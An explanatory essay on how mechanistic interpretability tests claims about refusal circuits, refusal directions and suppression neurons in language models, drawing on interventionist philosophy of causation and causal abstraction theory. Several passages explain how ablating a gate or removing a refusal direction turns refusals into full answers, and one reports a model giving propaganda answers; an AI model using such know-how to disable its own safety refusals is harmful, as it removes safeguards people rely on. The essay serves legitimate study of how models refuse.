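# When a circuit claim explains a language model's behaviour: interventionist criteria, causal abstraction, and the cases of refusal and output suppression

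## What are refusal circuits and suppression neurons, and how are they tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a neural network to work out how they produce its behaviour. Much of its recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that make it decline requests, and the parts that make certain words less likely in its output. They give these parts names such as "refusal circuit" and "suppression neuron".

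A chat model asked for help with something harmful may reply that it cannot assist. Its developers trained it to do so, but training adjusts billions of numbers at once and leaves no record of which ones matter for this behaviour. Researchers who examine such a model sometimes report that one internal component is responsible. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, made a more limited claim about Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters and 1,152 attention heads. After testing ten heads closely, Frank identified one as the strongest candidate for the component that starts the process ending in refusal. Swapping that head's activity between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one closed only about 1 percent of the gap Frank was measuring, and the head cannot produce a refusal without the components that come after it.

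### From text to token scores

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

The description that most of this research relies on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a *residual stream*, which is simply a running sum. It starts as the token's own vector, and every component in every layer adds its output to it. If $h_\ell$ is the state of the stream after layer $\ell$, then

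$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell.$$

The stream does no processing of its own. All communication between layers goes through it, and whatever one component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that usually makes little difference to this picture.)

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, takes some information from the streams at those positions, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The head computes the weights separately from the information it copies. The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel, and each typically handles a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 of the thousands of dimensions in a large model.

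The feed-forward part treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. Each of the intermediate numbers is a *neuron*. A neuron's input side is the pattern in the stream that makes it active, and its output side is the fixed vector it adds in proportion to its activity. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

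After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* converts the state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. A refusal begins with the model assigning a high probability to an opening such as "Sorry" or "I cannot".

Because the final state is a sum of the components' outputs, researchers can divide any token's score among those components. This division is useful but misleading, because it counts only direct contributions. The head Frank studies supplies less than 1 percent of the direct signal for refusal in Qwen3-8B, so researchers ranking components by direct contribution would have missed it. If Frank is right, this head affects refusal through other heads.

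### What a claim can name

The simplest claims about refusal and suppression concern a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the ideal case: a neuron that is active whenever the text contains the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter changes it. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader, which researchers call polysemanticity. Switching off such a neuron to remove one concept may therefore disturb others.

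A *direction* is a vector in the space of activations, the values that the model's parts take during a run. It can combine many neurons or many dimensions of the residual stream. There is little reason to expect the stream's individual axes to mean anything, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A direction doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and projecting a state onto it measures how strongly the state expresses whatever the direction represents. The best-known example here is the refusal direction, usually the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones.

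Researchers find *sparse-autoencoder features* in another way. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that they train on a model's activations. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them, and people or other models then label the listed directions by looking at the texts on which they are active. The method owes much to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Autoencoders have produced millions of features, many of them easier to interpret than neurons. Barez and colleagues caution, however, that many may play no causal part in the model, and that the hypothesis itself remains unproven for large language models. (They use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept.)

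A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In the standard example, two attention heads lead the model to continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B with C. The earlier head stores at each position which token came before it, so the position of C holds the information that B preceded it. At the second B, the later head attends to the position with that information and raises the score of C. Neither head can do this alone, so a claim about the circuit covers the connection between the heads as well as the heads themselves.

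Claims about refusal usually treat attention heads as parts of such a circuit, but they need not be its main parts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares models after different kinds of post-training, uses 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to search for refusal circuits, and allows for circuits in which feed-forward blocks account for most of the effect. Some circuits are meant to explain a behaviour across a set of prompts, while others trace how the model arrived at one token on one prompt.

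### Ablation, steering and interchange

Researchers test these claims by intervening on the model. They set a part of it to a chosen value, overriding the value it would normally have, and observe what changes. This is far easier in a neural network than in a brain because researchers have full access to the network.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or an average value, or by projecting out a direction. For example, an experimenter holds one neuron at zero and checks whether the model still refuses a request. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the method with the study of brain lesions. As with lesions, when many neurons jointly represent a concept, damaging a few of them affects more than the function under study. A null result is also hard to interpret, because another component may carry the same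 information and preserve the behaviour.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, so that a state $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For instance, adding enough of the refusal direction may make a model decline a harmless request. This is evidence that the direction can influence refusal, but it is weaker evidence about how the model refuses without steering, since the added vector may change several features at once or affect refusal through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

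An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, replaces a component's value on one input, the base, with the value the model computed for that component on another input, the source. In Millière and Buckner's example, the base is "The capital of Germany is", which the model would normally complete with "Berlin", and the source is "The capital of France is". If replacing a single component's value makes the model complete the base with "Paris", that component carried information about the country and the later computation used it.

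The same method can trace a link between two groups of components involved in refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) examines attention heads that respond to harmful content ("detection heads") and later heads that push the model towards declining ("refusal heads"). Ablating the detection heads weakened the refusal heads, but that alone did not show whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads or both depend on something earlier. The researchers therefore swapped only the detection heads' output between paired harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, the neutral output lowered the refusal heads' contribution on harmful prompts and the harmful output raised it on neutral ones. The swaps accounted for 19.5 to 34.6 percent of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in one direction and 39.4 to 70.6 percent in the other. This is good evidence that detection heads influence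 refusal heads, though other components account for a good part of the gap. The experiment also measured an internal signal, not whether the model wrote a refusal.

Frank's figure of about 1 percent also comes from an interchange, which was run in both directions. Giving the head its harmless-prompt value during a sensitive prompt tests whether the head was needed for the effect, and the result was 1.13 percent of the gap. Giving the head its sensitive-prompt value during a harmless prompt tests whether it can produce the effect by itself, and this moved the measure by 0.34 percent. Both effects are small, but when Frank tested them jointly by multiplying them, none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data gave a product as large.

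### Decoding information and showing its use

Much of the evidence about model internals involves no intervention. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents that word.

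Frank reports that, in a companion study, probes detected politically sensitive content in the activations of four models with 93.8 to 99.0 percent accuracy, on categories of question held out from the probes' training. Yet the models' answers in Chinese had little in common. Reviewers labelled 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as propaganda, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88 percent of cases and refused in the other 12 percent. All four models carried the information, so its presence cannot be what determined the response.

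Even the claim that information is present needs a control. Frank found that probes could score 100 percent on political content, but probes trained on shuffled labels could too, even though shuffling removes any real pattern to learn. The shuffled-label probes fell to chance only when tested on a category missing from training, where probes trained on the correct labels still scored 91 to 100 percent.

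A probe becomes evidence of use when an intervention follows it. If $w$ is the direction that the probe relies on, an experimenter can remove it from a state $h$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and see whether behaviour changes. This is ablation of a direction. A more demanding version changes the information instead of deleting it. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, and its choice between singular and plural verbs. The researchers found the directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside it, moved the model's internal state across that boundary, and checked whether errors in verb agreement rose and fell as linguistic theory predicts. A match of this kind is hard to put down to general damage.

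### Refusal and suppression

The following sections examine two families of claims. The first concerns how a model gets from recognising harmful content to declining the request. Frank calls this step "routing" and describes a *gate*, a component whose state influences whether later components produce a refusal, followed by heads that amplify the signal. *From Detection to Refusal* divides the process in a broadly similar way. Claims about the refusal direction also belong to this family, though they are about a vector and need not specify which components produce it or respond to it.

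The other family acts on the output scores, whatever the topic of the text. A *suppression neuron* lowers the probability of a specific set of tokens when it is active. An *entropy neuron* changes how spread out the whole distribution is while hardly favouring any token. Suppose that three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 percent. A suppression neuron that takes 2 off the first score leaves the first two tokens level at about 47 percent each. An entropy neuron that halves all three scores gives about 67, 24 and 9 percent, which keeps the order but spreads the probability more evenly. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed related neurons whose output points almost opposite to their input, and suggested that these may delete what other components have written to the residual stream.

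Researchers disagree about when findings like these amount to an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use "mechanistic" for anything from a description of a model's internals to a causal account of them, and that some require a complete causal pathway from input to output. A probe for harmful content would count as mechanistic in the broad sense. The attention head Frank describes would not meet the strictest requirement, because it starts a process that other components finish.

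## What must a causal explanation do, on the interventionist account?

The disagreement over what counts as mechanistic is partly a disagreement about explanation, which philosophers of science have studied for much longer. Interventionism, one of their leading accounts, suits neural networks well because it ties causation to what experiments would show. James Woodward set it out in full in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, an explanation identifies the factors that made a difference to an outcome and shows how the outcome would have changed if those factors had been different. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt this account for computational systems, including neural networks, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

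### What would have happened otherwise

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate the idea with a plant whose height $Y$ depends on the water $X_1$ and the fertiliser $X_2$ it receives:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U,$$

where $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. This is no law of nature. But if the equation correctly gives how much taller the plant would have grown with a little more water, it explains something about the plant's height. Woodward had already argued against the older view that every explanation must appeal to a law, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000). A relationship can explain even if it holds only in a limited domain and has exceptions outside it. That is good news for claims about refusal, since nobody expects a finding about one attention head in Qwen3-8B to hold for every model.

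A correlation alone doesn't answer questions of this kind. In one of Woodward's examples, changes in air pressure cause both storms and barometer readings, so the readings predict the storms, but nailing the needle to a random position would not affect the weather. The output of a probe that detects harmful content may likewise predict a model's behaviour without affecting it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a pair of equations that make the problem exact. To apply them to refusal, let $X$ be the activity of a detection head, $Y$ the activity of a refusal head and $Z$ the score for refusing, with $U$ and $V$ as other influences:

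$$Y = aX + U, \qquad Z = bX + cY + V.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V).$$

Researchers who record only $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ cannot tell whether the original or the rewritten equation for $Z$ describes the causal structure, because both fit every observation equally well. But when $c$ is not zero, the two equations predict different results from ablating the refusal head. The score changes if the original is right, but not if the rewritten one is, because the head's activity is then only a by-product.

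Interventionism also treats absences as causes, which matters for output suppression. A gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death, because watering it would have kept it alive. On some rival theories, it is not a cause, because no energy passes from the gardener to the plant. If a word appears in a model's output because a suppression neuron stayed inactive, then on the interventionist account that inactivity is one of the causes, even though the neuron added nothing to the residual stream.

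### Conditions on an ideal intervention

Some ways of changing $X$ are poor tests of whether $X$ causes $Y$. Woodward therefore sets four conditions on an intervention $I$, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In an ablation experiment, $X$ might be an attention head's output, $Y$ the model's response, and $I$ the code that overwrites the head's output.

First, $I$ must be the only cause of $X$, so that $X$ no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. Setting a head's output to zero meets this condition, because the output is then zero whatever the prompt. Steering does not, because the steered state $h + \alpha v$ still varies with the prompt. Steering does satisfy Woodward's earlier, less strict wording, which requires only that the *change* in $X$ be due to the intervention. Geiger and colleagues reserve the term "hard intervention" for replacing a variable's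 rule with a constant, but also allow a wider class of changes to a model. Steering is therefore a real test, but of the effect of shifting the state the prompt produced, which may differ from one prompt to the next.

Next, $I$ must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. The placebo effect is the standard example of a violation: patients recover because they know they are being treated, not because of the drug. Code that zeroes a head's output meets this requirement if $X$ is that output. But a researcher might try to intervene on the model's representation of harm by ablating a neuron that also responds to medical vocabulary. Losing the medical information might change the response by itself, so the ablation can be a poor intervention on the concept of harm even if it is an ideal intervention on the neuron.

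The third condition is that nothing that causes $I$ may also affect $Y$ by another route. If doctors give a drug mainly to their healthier patients, health influences both the treatment and the recovery. A researcher who ablated a head only on harmless prompts, and compared the results with untouched runs on harmful ones, would make the same mistake. Running the same prompt with and without the ablation avoids it. Woodward points out that a medical trial needs a control group because it cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it. Researchers can test a language model under both conditions, provided they compare probabilities directly or control the random choice of tokens.

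Finally, $I$ must leave every other cause of $Y$ unchanged, except those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$. If a drug works by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death is on that path, so it doesn't invalidate the trial. Similarly, the condition allows the changes in later layers that result from ablating a head. The earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer keep their values. Removing a direction from every layer at once is a legitimate intervention on that direction throughout the model, but it provides little evidence about any single layer.

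Ablation therefore meets the conditions more cleanly than most experiments on people could, provided the claim is about the component researchers ablated. But it can still set that component to a value the model would never produce, and the model's response to an unusual value may show how it behaves when damaged.

All four conditions use the notion of a cause, and Woodward accepts that they therefore cannot define causation in non-causal terms. We can still use them, because checking them requires knowledge of *other* causal relationships, not of whether $X$ causes $Y$. Those other relationships are unusually easy to check in a neural network, since the architecture fixes which parts can influence which.

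### Refused rather than what?

An experiment of this kind compares two settings of $X$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly gives the causal effect as a difference,

$$Y_{\text{do}(x),\,B} - Y_{\text{do}(x'),\,B},$$

between the outcome when an intervention sets $X$ to $x$ and the outcome when it sets $X$ to $x'$, in background circumstances $B$. In a system that is not linear, the size of the effect depends on $B$. This is one reason why swaps during harmful prompts and swaps during neutral ones, as in *From Detection to Refusal*, can account for different shares of the gap.

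The outcome needs a contrast too. "Why did the model refuse?" could mean "why did it refuse rather than comply?" or "why did it refuse rather than give a partial answer?", and these can have different answers. Suppose that ablating head A turns refusals into full answers, while ablating head B turns them into partial answers that leave out the dangerous details. Head A then helps to explain why the model refused rather than complied, and head B helps to explain why it refused rather than gave a partial answer. A researcher who sorted responses only into refusals and non-refusals would report the same result for both heads.

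In Frank's comparison of models, measuring only refusal would put Qwen2.5-7B's propaganda and GLM-4-9B's accurate answers in the same category.

### Invariance and depth

A relationship is *invariant* if it still holds when someone intervenes on its variables. To explain anything, a relationship must hold under at least some interventions that should change the outcome. The link between barometers and storms explains nothing because it holds under no such intervention. Invariance comes in degrees, which Hitchcock and Woodward use to explain why some explanations are deeper than others. The plant equation holds under some interventions, but it is shallow because a theory of how plants grow would still hold in conditions where the equation fails.

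In their view, perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates an object's fall time to the height of the drop. It fails on Mars, and for drops from heights that are large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also show what Galileo's law depends on. Similarly, if a certain head is found to raise the refusal score on English prompts about weapons, the language and topic are background conditions. A deeper explanation might describe how the score depends on the strength of the signal reaching the head, and how language and topic alter that signal.

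A relationship can also hold at too few points. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a formula that agrees with Galileo's law only at a handful of heights. They deny that it explains anything, because an explanatory relationship should hold throughout some range around the actual values. Simple ablation is seriously limited in this respect, because it compares a component's normal value with a single alternative, and countless rules could fit those two points. Steering at several strengths, or interchange with many different sources, rules some of them out.

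How a variable reaches its new value may also matter. Pouring a whole season's water on a plant on the last day will not make it much taller, so total water is too coarse a variable. The average strength of the refusal direction across a prompt could also be too coarse, if it matters at which token the signal appears.

An explanation does not become deeper just by applying to more systems. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine one neural circuit found in animals from snails to humans, and another found in a single species of snail. Findings about the widespread circuit cover more animals, but they do not explain any one animal more deeply if both sets of findings hold under the same interventions. Similarly, finding a refusal direction in ten models makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but does not by itself deepen the explanation of refusal in the first model. A deeper explanation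 can also be less accurate. A formula fitted to one model's responses may predict its refusals better than an account of the mechanism does.

### Does the part belong to the mechanism?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. A component can affect refusal without belonging to the mechanism for it. For example, ablating a head that keeps sentences grammatical might disrupt refusals along with everything else the model writes.

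The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called *mutual manipulability* in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Under this test, a part of a system belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Neuroscientists damage or stimulate a brain region to see whether memory changes, and they give people a memory task to see whether the region becomes active. For refusal, a researcher would ablate a head and look for fewer refusals, then make the model refuse and look for a change in the head's activity. The head that handles grammar would probably fail the second half of the test, because its activity is much the same whether or not the model refuses.

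Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, object that the second half cannot involve an ideal intervention. Refusing consists of what the model's parts do and is not a separate event that acts on them. So anything that changes the behaviour of the whole must change some of the parts directly, which breaks the condition against bypass routes. They argue that relaxing this condition does not help, since the part and the whole might then change together only because the intervention affected both.

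Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). On their reading, the experimenter in the second kind of study intervenes on the *input* to the mechanism, for example by setting a memory task. This study then shows that the input affects the part, and the first kind shows that the part affects the output. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and together they are meant to establish that the part lies on a causal path between input and output.

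This reply works well for language models, where the prompt comes before the head's activity and the response comes after it, but it leaves a gap. A head might respond to harmful words and also affect refusal through an unrelated part of its output, such as information about tone. Each experiment would then succeed, even though harmful content would not cause refusal through this head. An interchange intervention addresses this gap by giving the head the value that a harmful prompt actually produces.

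Williams and colleagues add that a component at one level can be a mechanism at a lower one. For example, a biological neuron's firing depends on ion channels opening and closing. Attention heads could therefore pass Craver's test without being the only correct way to divide a model into parts.

### Simplicity, unification and other virtues

More than one explanation may be consistent with the results of causal experiments. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and offered explanations of the same model. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between such explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They require every valid explanation to be causal and falsifiable, so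 the virtues rank only explanations that meet both requirements.

One virtue is simplicity, which they measure by the number of entities an explanation posits, by the length of its description, or by the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can disagree. Another is being *hard to vary*. If $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity, then $E$ is hard to vary when no small edit to it increases

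$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E).$$

Suppose ablating a proposed gate stops most refusals but not those about weapons, and a researcher adds "except for weapons" to the explanation. If the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity, the original explanation was not hard to vary.

*Unification* is the extent to which an explanation connects observations, beyond what it predicts about each one separately. For two observations $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is the average, over the data the explanation predicts, of

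$$\log \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)}.$$

Suppose two explanations each assign a probability of 1/2 to a model refusing a request in English and 1/2 to its refusing the same request in French. In the first, one gate handles both languages, so the outcomes always match and the probability of two refusals is 1/2. This is twice the 1/4 given by multiplying the separate probabilities, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is one bit. In the second, each language has its own independent gate, so the ratio is 1 and the explanation does not unify the two refusals.

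Hitchcock and Woodward criticised Philip Kitcher's earlier theory, which based explanation on unification. A man's taking birth control pills does not explain why he does not become pregnant. Kitcher rejects the pill explanation because a more unified one is available, but by the same reasoning Galileo's law would explain nothing once Newton's laws were known. Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely avoid this objection because their causal requirement excludes the pills before unification is considered. Experiments can also settle some of the choices that the virtues are meant to guide. To decide whether there is one gate or two, researchers could ablate the gate they found with English prompts and test the model in French.

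A complete mathematical description of a language model would correctly predict the result of every intervention, but Millière and Buckner argue that it would be useless as an explanation of the model's behaviour in specific contexts. If they are right, an explanation must answer what-if questions and also be simple, which means leaving out most of what is true of the model.

Researchers disagree about how much a causal explanation may leave out. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations. They argue that each model has a single ideal explanation that explanations of the second kind should match. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network,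 and would judge each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

### Control, mediation, implementation and generalisation

These accounts suggest an ordering of claims about refusal from weaker to stronger, though this ordering is a synthesis and not an established scale in the field.

A *control claim* is the claim that changing a component changes the behaviour. Supporting it requires an intervention that meets Woodward's conditions and a comparison with a change of equal size elsewhere, such as adding a random vector. If adding the refusal direction makes a model decline a harmless request and adding the random vector does not, the direction controls refusal. This test does not show whether the direction has any role when nobody adds it.

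A *mediation claim* holds that the component carries the effect in ordinary runs. The evidence comes from interchange between matched prompts. Let $M(x)$ be the component's value on a harmless prompt $x$, and $M(x')$ its value on a harmful prompt $x'$. The part of the effect that passes through the component is

$$Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)).$$

Suppose the refusal score is 0 on the harmless prompt and 10 on the harmful one. If giving the component its value from the harmful prompt raises the score on the harmless prompt to 3, the component carries 30 percent of the effect in the harmless-to-harmful direction. *From Detection to Refusal* supports a claim of this kind about its detection heads, where the outcome is the refusal heads' contribution.

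An *implementation claim* goes further and gives a causal model that predicts the results of interchange. Geiger and colleagues analyse implementation as causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the network and on the simpler causal model to have matching effects. A very simple causal model of refusal might have three variables: whether the content is sensitive ($D$), whether the gate is on ($G$) and whether the language model refuses ($R$), with the rules $G = D$ and $R = G$. It predicts that the language model will not refuse a sensitive prompt if the gate is set to the value it takes on a harmless one. To support the claim, researchers would need to test such predictions for each internal variable over many pairs of prompts. The attention head that Frank describes in Qwen3-8B has too small an effect to be $G$ on its own, and Frank does not claim that it is. A successful causal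 model would need to match $G$ to a larger set of components or give the head a much smaller role.

A *generalisation claim* holds that the same causal model also predicts new cases. Researchers must fix the model and its correspondence with parts of the network before they run the new tests. For instance, a gate model developed on English requests about weapons should also predict how interchange will affect refusals of French requests about fraud. New categories matter because, as in Frank's test of probes, success on familiar material can occur without a real underlying pattern.

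## When does a network implement a simpler causal model?

In the three-variable model of refusal, the gate copies the detector ($G = D$), so no swap between prompts could tell one from the other. A second input separates them. Let $h$ be 1 if the request is harmful, and let $c$ be 1 if the context licenses an answer, as when a hospital pharmacist asks about lethal doses. The gate is on if the request is harmful and nothing licenses an answer, and the model refuses if the gate is on:

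$$G = h \wedge \neg c, \qquad R = G.$$

A network could refuse exactly the right requests without following these rules internally. The theory of causal abstraction defines what else must be true for the network to implement them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the theory in its most general form so far for neural networks and propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

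### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model is a pair $\mathcal{M} = (\mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F})$, where $\mathbf{V}$ is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains, for each variable $X$, a rule $\mathcal{F}_X$ that determines the value of $X$ from the values of other variables. The refusal model has four variables, $h$, $c$, $G$ and $R$. The experimenter sets the two inputs by choosing a prompt. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, working forward from the inputs gives every variable exactly one value. $\text{Run}(\mathcal{M})$ is this complete set of values.

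A neural network is also a causal model, but a far more detailed one. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights and nonlinear functions define the rules that relate them.

Setting the gate to 1 is a *hard intervention*, which replaces the gate's rule with a constant. In the new model $\mathcal{M}_{G \leftarrow 1}$, $G$ no longer depends on $h$ or $c$, and the model refuses even a harmless request. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable takes when the model runs on the source input.

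Hard interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second hard intervention on the same variable replaces the first.

### Matching the effects of interventions

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network (the low-level model) and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler, high-level model. Comparing them requires two translations. The map $\tau$ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of $\mathcal{H}$, and the map $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on $\mathcal{H}$. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is an *exact transformation* of $\mathcal{L}$ if

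$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simpler model. (The full definition adds that if one intervention extends another, their translations must do so too.)

Suppose a researcher believes that a certain component is the gate. The base is a harmless request and the source is a harmful one, both with no special context. After the swap, the network refuses. In the simpler model, the gate is on for the source, so the matching intervention sets $G$ to 1 on the base, which also produces a refusal. The network and the simpler model therefore agree for this swap. An exact transformation requires them to agree for every swap, on the values of all the variables as well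 as on the response.

How demanding this is depends on what $\mathcal{H}$ contains. If it had only the inputs and $R$, $\omega$ would cover only changes of prompt, and every network that refused the right requests would pass. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that some familiar experiments test causal models that are only slightly richer. An ablation experiment corresponds to a model with an input, an output and a switch for whether the experimenter has erased the concept. The model has no variable for the concept itself, so the experiment can show that the network uses the concept but not how. Mediation analysis corresponds to a chain from input to component to output, with no rule for what the component computes. The refusal model includes such a rule, so it can fail in more ways.

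Geiger and colleagues trace exact transformation to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), who defined it only for hard interventions. Under the 2017 definition, one model is an exact transformation of another if *some* suitable $\omega$ exists, whereas the later definition applies to a particular pair of maps. Geiger and colleagues consider this difference inessential.

### Giving each variable its own part of the network

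An exact transformation need not say where in the network each high-level variable is. In 2019 Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter relation that does, and gave examples of exact transformations that fail to meet it. In this stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, each high-level variable $X$ has its own group of low-level variables $\Pi_X$, and no two groups overlap. A function $\pi_X$ converts the state of the group into a value of $X$. Low-level variables that belong to no group are simply ignored. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a state of the network and $\mathbf{v}_{\Pi_X}$ is the part of it that concerns the group for $X$, then the translation of the whole state is just the collection of these separate translations:

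$$\tau_\pi(\mathbf{v}) = \big(\pi_X(\mathbf{v}_{\Pi_X})\big)_{X \in \mathbf{V}_\mathcal{H}}.$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if $\tau_\pi$ and the map between interventions that follows from it form an exact transformation. The groups and their functions make up the alignment map.

A very small network can illustrate this. Let one of its neurons compute

$$n = \max(0,\, h - c),$$

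and let the network refuse when $n$ is above one half. The neuron is 1 when the request is harmful and unlicensed, and 0 for the other three combinations. If $\Pi_G$ contains only this neuron and $\pi_G$ leaves its value as it is, then the refusal model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment map of this kind breaks down into three operations. The first drops the variables that no group includes, such as neurons that only track the language of the request. The second merges each remaining group into one variable. The third merges values, so that many different patterns of activity count as "gate on". Merging values has a counterpart in the philosophy of causation. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked at a target because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly,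 the difference between a gate activity of 0.93 and one of 0.95 may be irrelevant to why a model refused.

Nobody knows $\pi_G$ in advance for a real network, so researchers construct it by running the network on each input, recording the state of the proposed group, and labelling that state with the value $G$ has in the simpler model for the same input. States that no input produces get no label, so the test covers only interchange interventions. The construction fails if a licensed and an unlicensed request put the group in the same state, because that state would need both labels. In that case, the proposed alignment is wrong.

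### Changing the coordinates

Trained networks rarely keep a concept in neurons of its own. Suppose a network computes the gate value $g = \max(0, h - c)$ and also a value $f$, which is 1 if the request is in French, but stores them as a mixture in two neurons:

$$n_1 = \frac{g - f}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{g + f}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Later layers recover the gate value as $(n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so neither neuron alone is the gate. If a researcher swaps only $n_1$ between two requests in the same language, the recovered value is the average of the two gate values, which is 0.5 when they differ. Swapping both neurons transfers the gate value correctly but also transfers the source's language. A causal model with separate variables for gate and language is therefore not a constructive abstraction of this network as it stands, because both variables would need the same two neurons.

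Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees solves the problem. The new coordinates $z_1 = (n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (n_2 - n_1)/\sqrt{2}$ are exactly $g$ and $f$. A change of this kind is a *translation*: a one-to-one function $\tau$ that describes every state of the network in new variables and loses nothing. If $\mathcal{F}$ now stands for the function that applies all of a model's rules at once, then the translated model has the rules

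$$\mathcal{F}^\tau = \tau \circ \mathcal{F} \circ \tau^{-1},$$

which means going back to the old coordinates, applying the old rules, and returning to the new coordinates. A translation is always an exact transformation.

Setting $z_1$ to a constant is a hard intervention on the translated model but not on the original neurons. To give the gate the value 1, an experimenter must set $n_1$ to $(1 - f)/\sqrt{2}$, which still depends on the language of the request. This is the main reason Geiger and colleagues had to extend the earlier theory. They allow operations, called *interventionals*, that modify a variable's existing rule. They accept a set of interventionals only if it behaves like a set of hard interventions, with the two properties about order and cancellation given earlier.

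A translation can also hide existing structure. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give an example with two binary variables. In the case of refusal, a network would store $c$ in one place and, in another, whether $h$ and $c$ differ. To set $h$ to 0, an experimenter would have to copy the current value of $c$ into the second place, because no fixed value would work for both values of $c$. The translation is still exact, but $h$ and $c$ no longer have separate groups. They prove that rearranging values within each group, or reordering the coordinates while keeping track of their groups, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those groups. Any other translation breaks at least one such abstraction, though perhaps not the one a researcher cares about.

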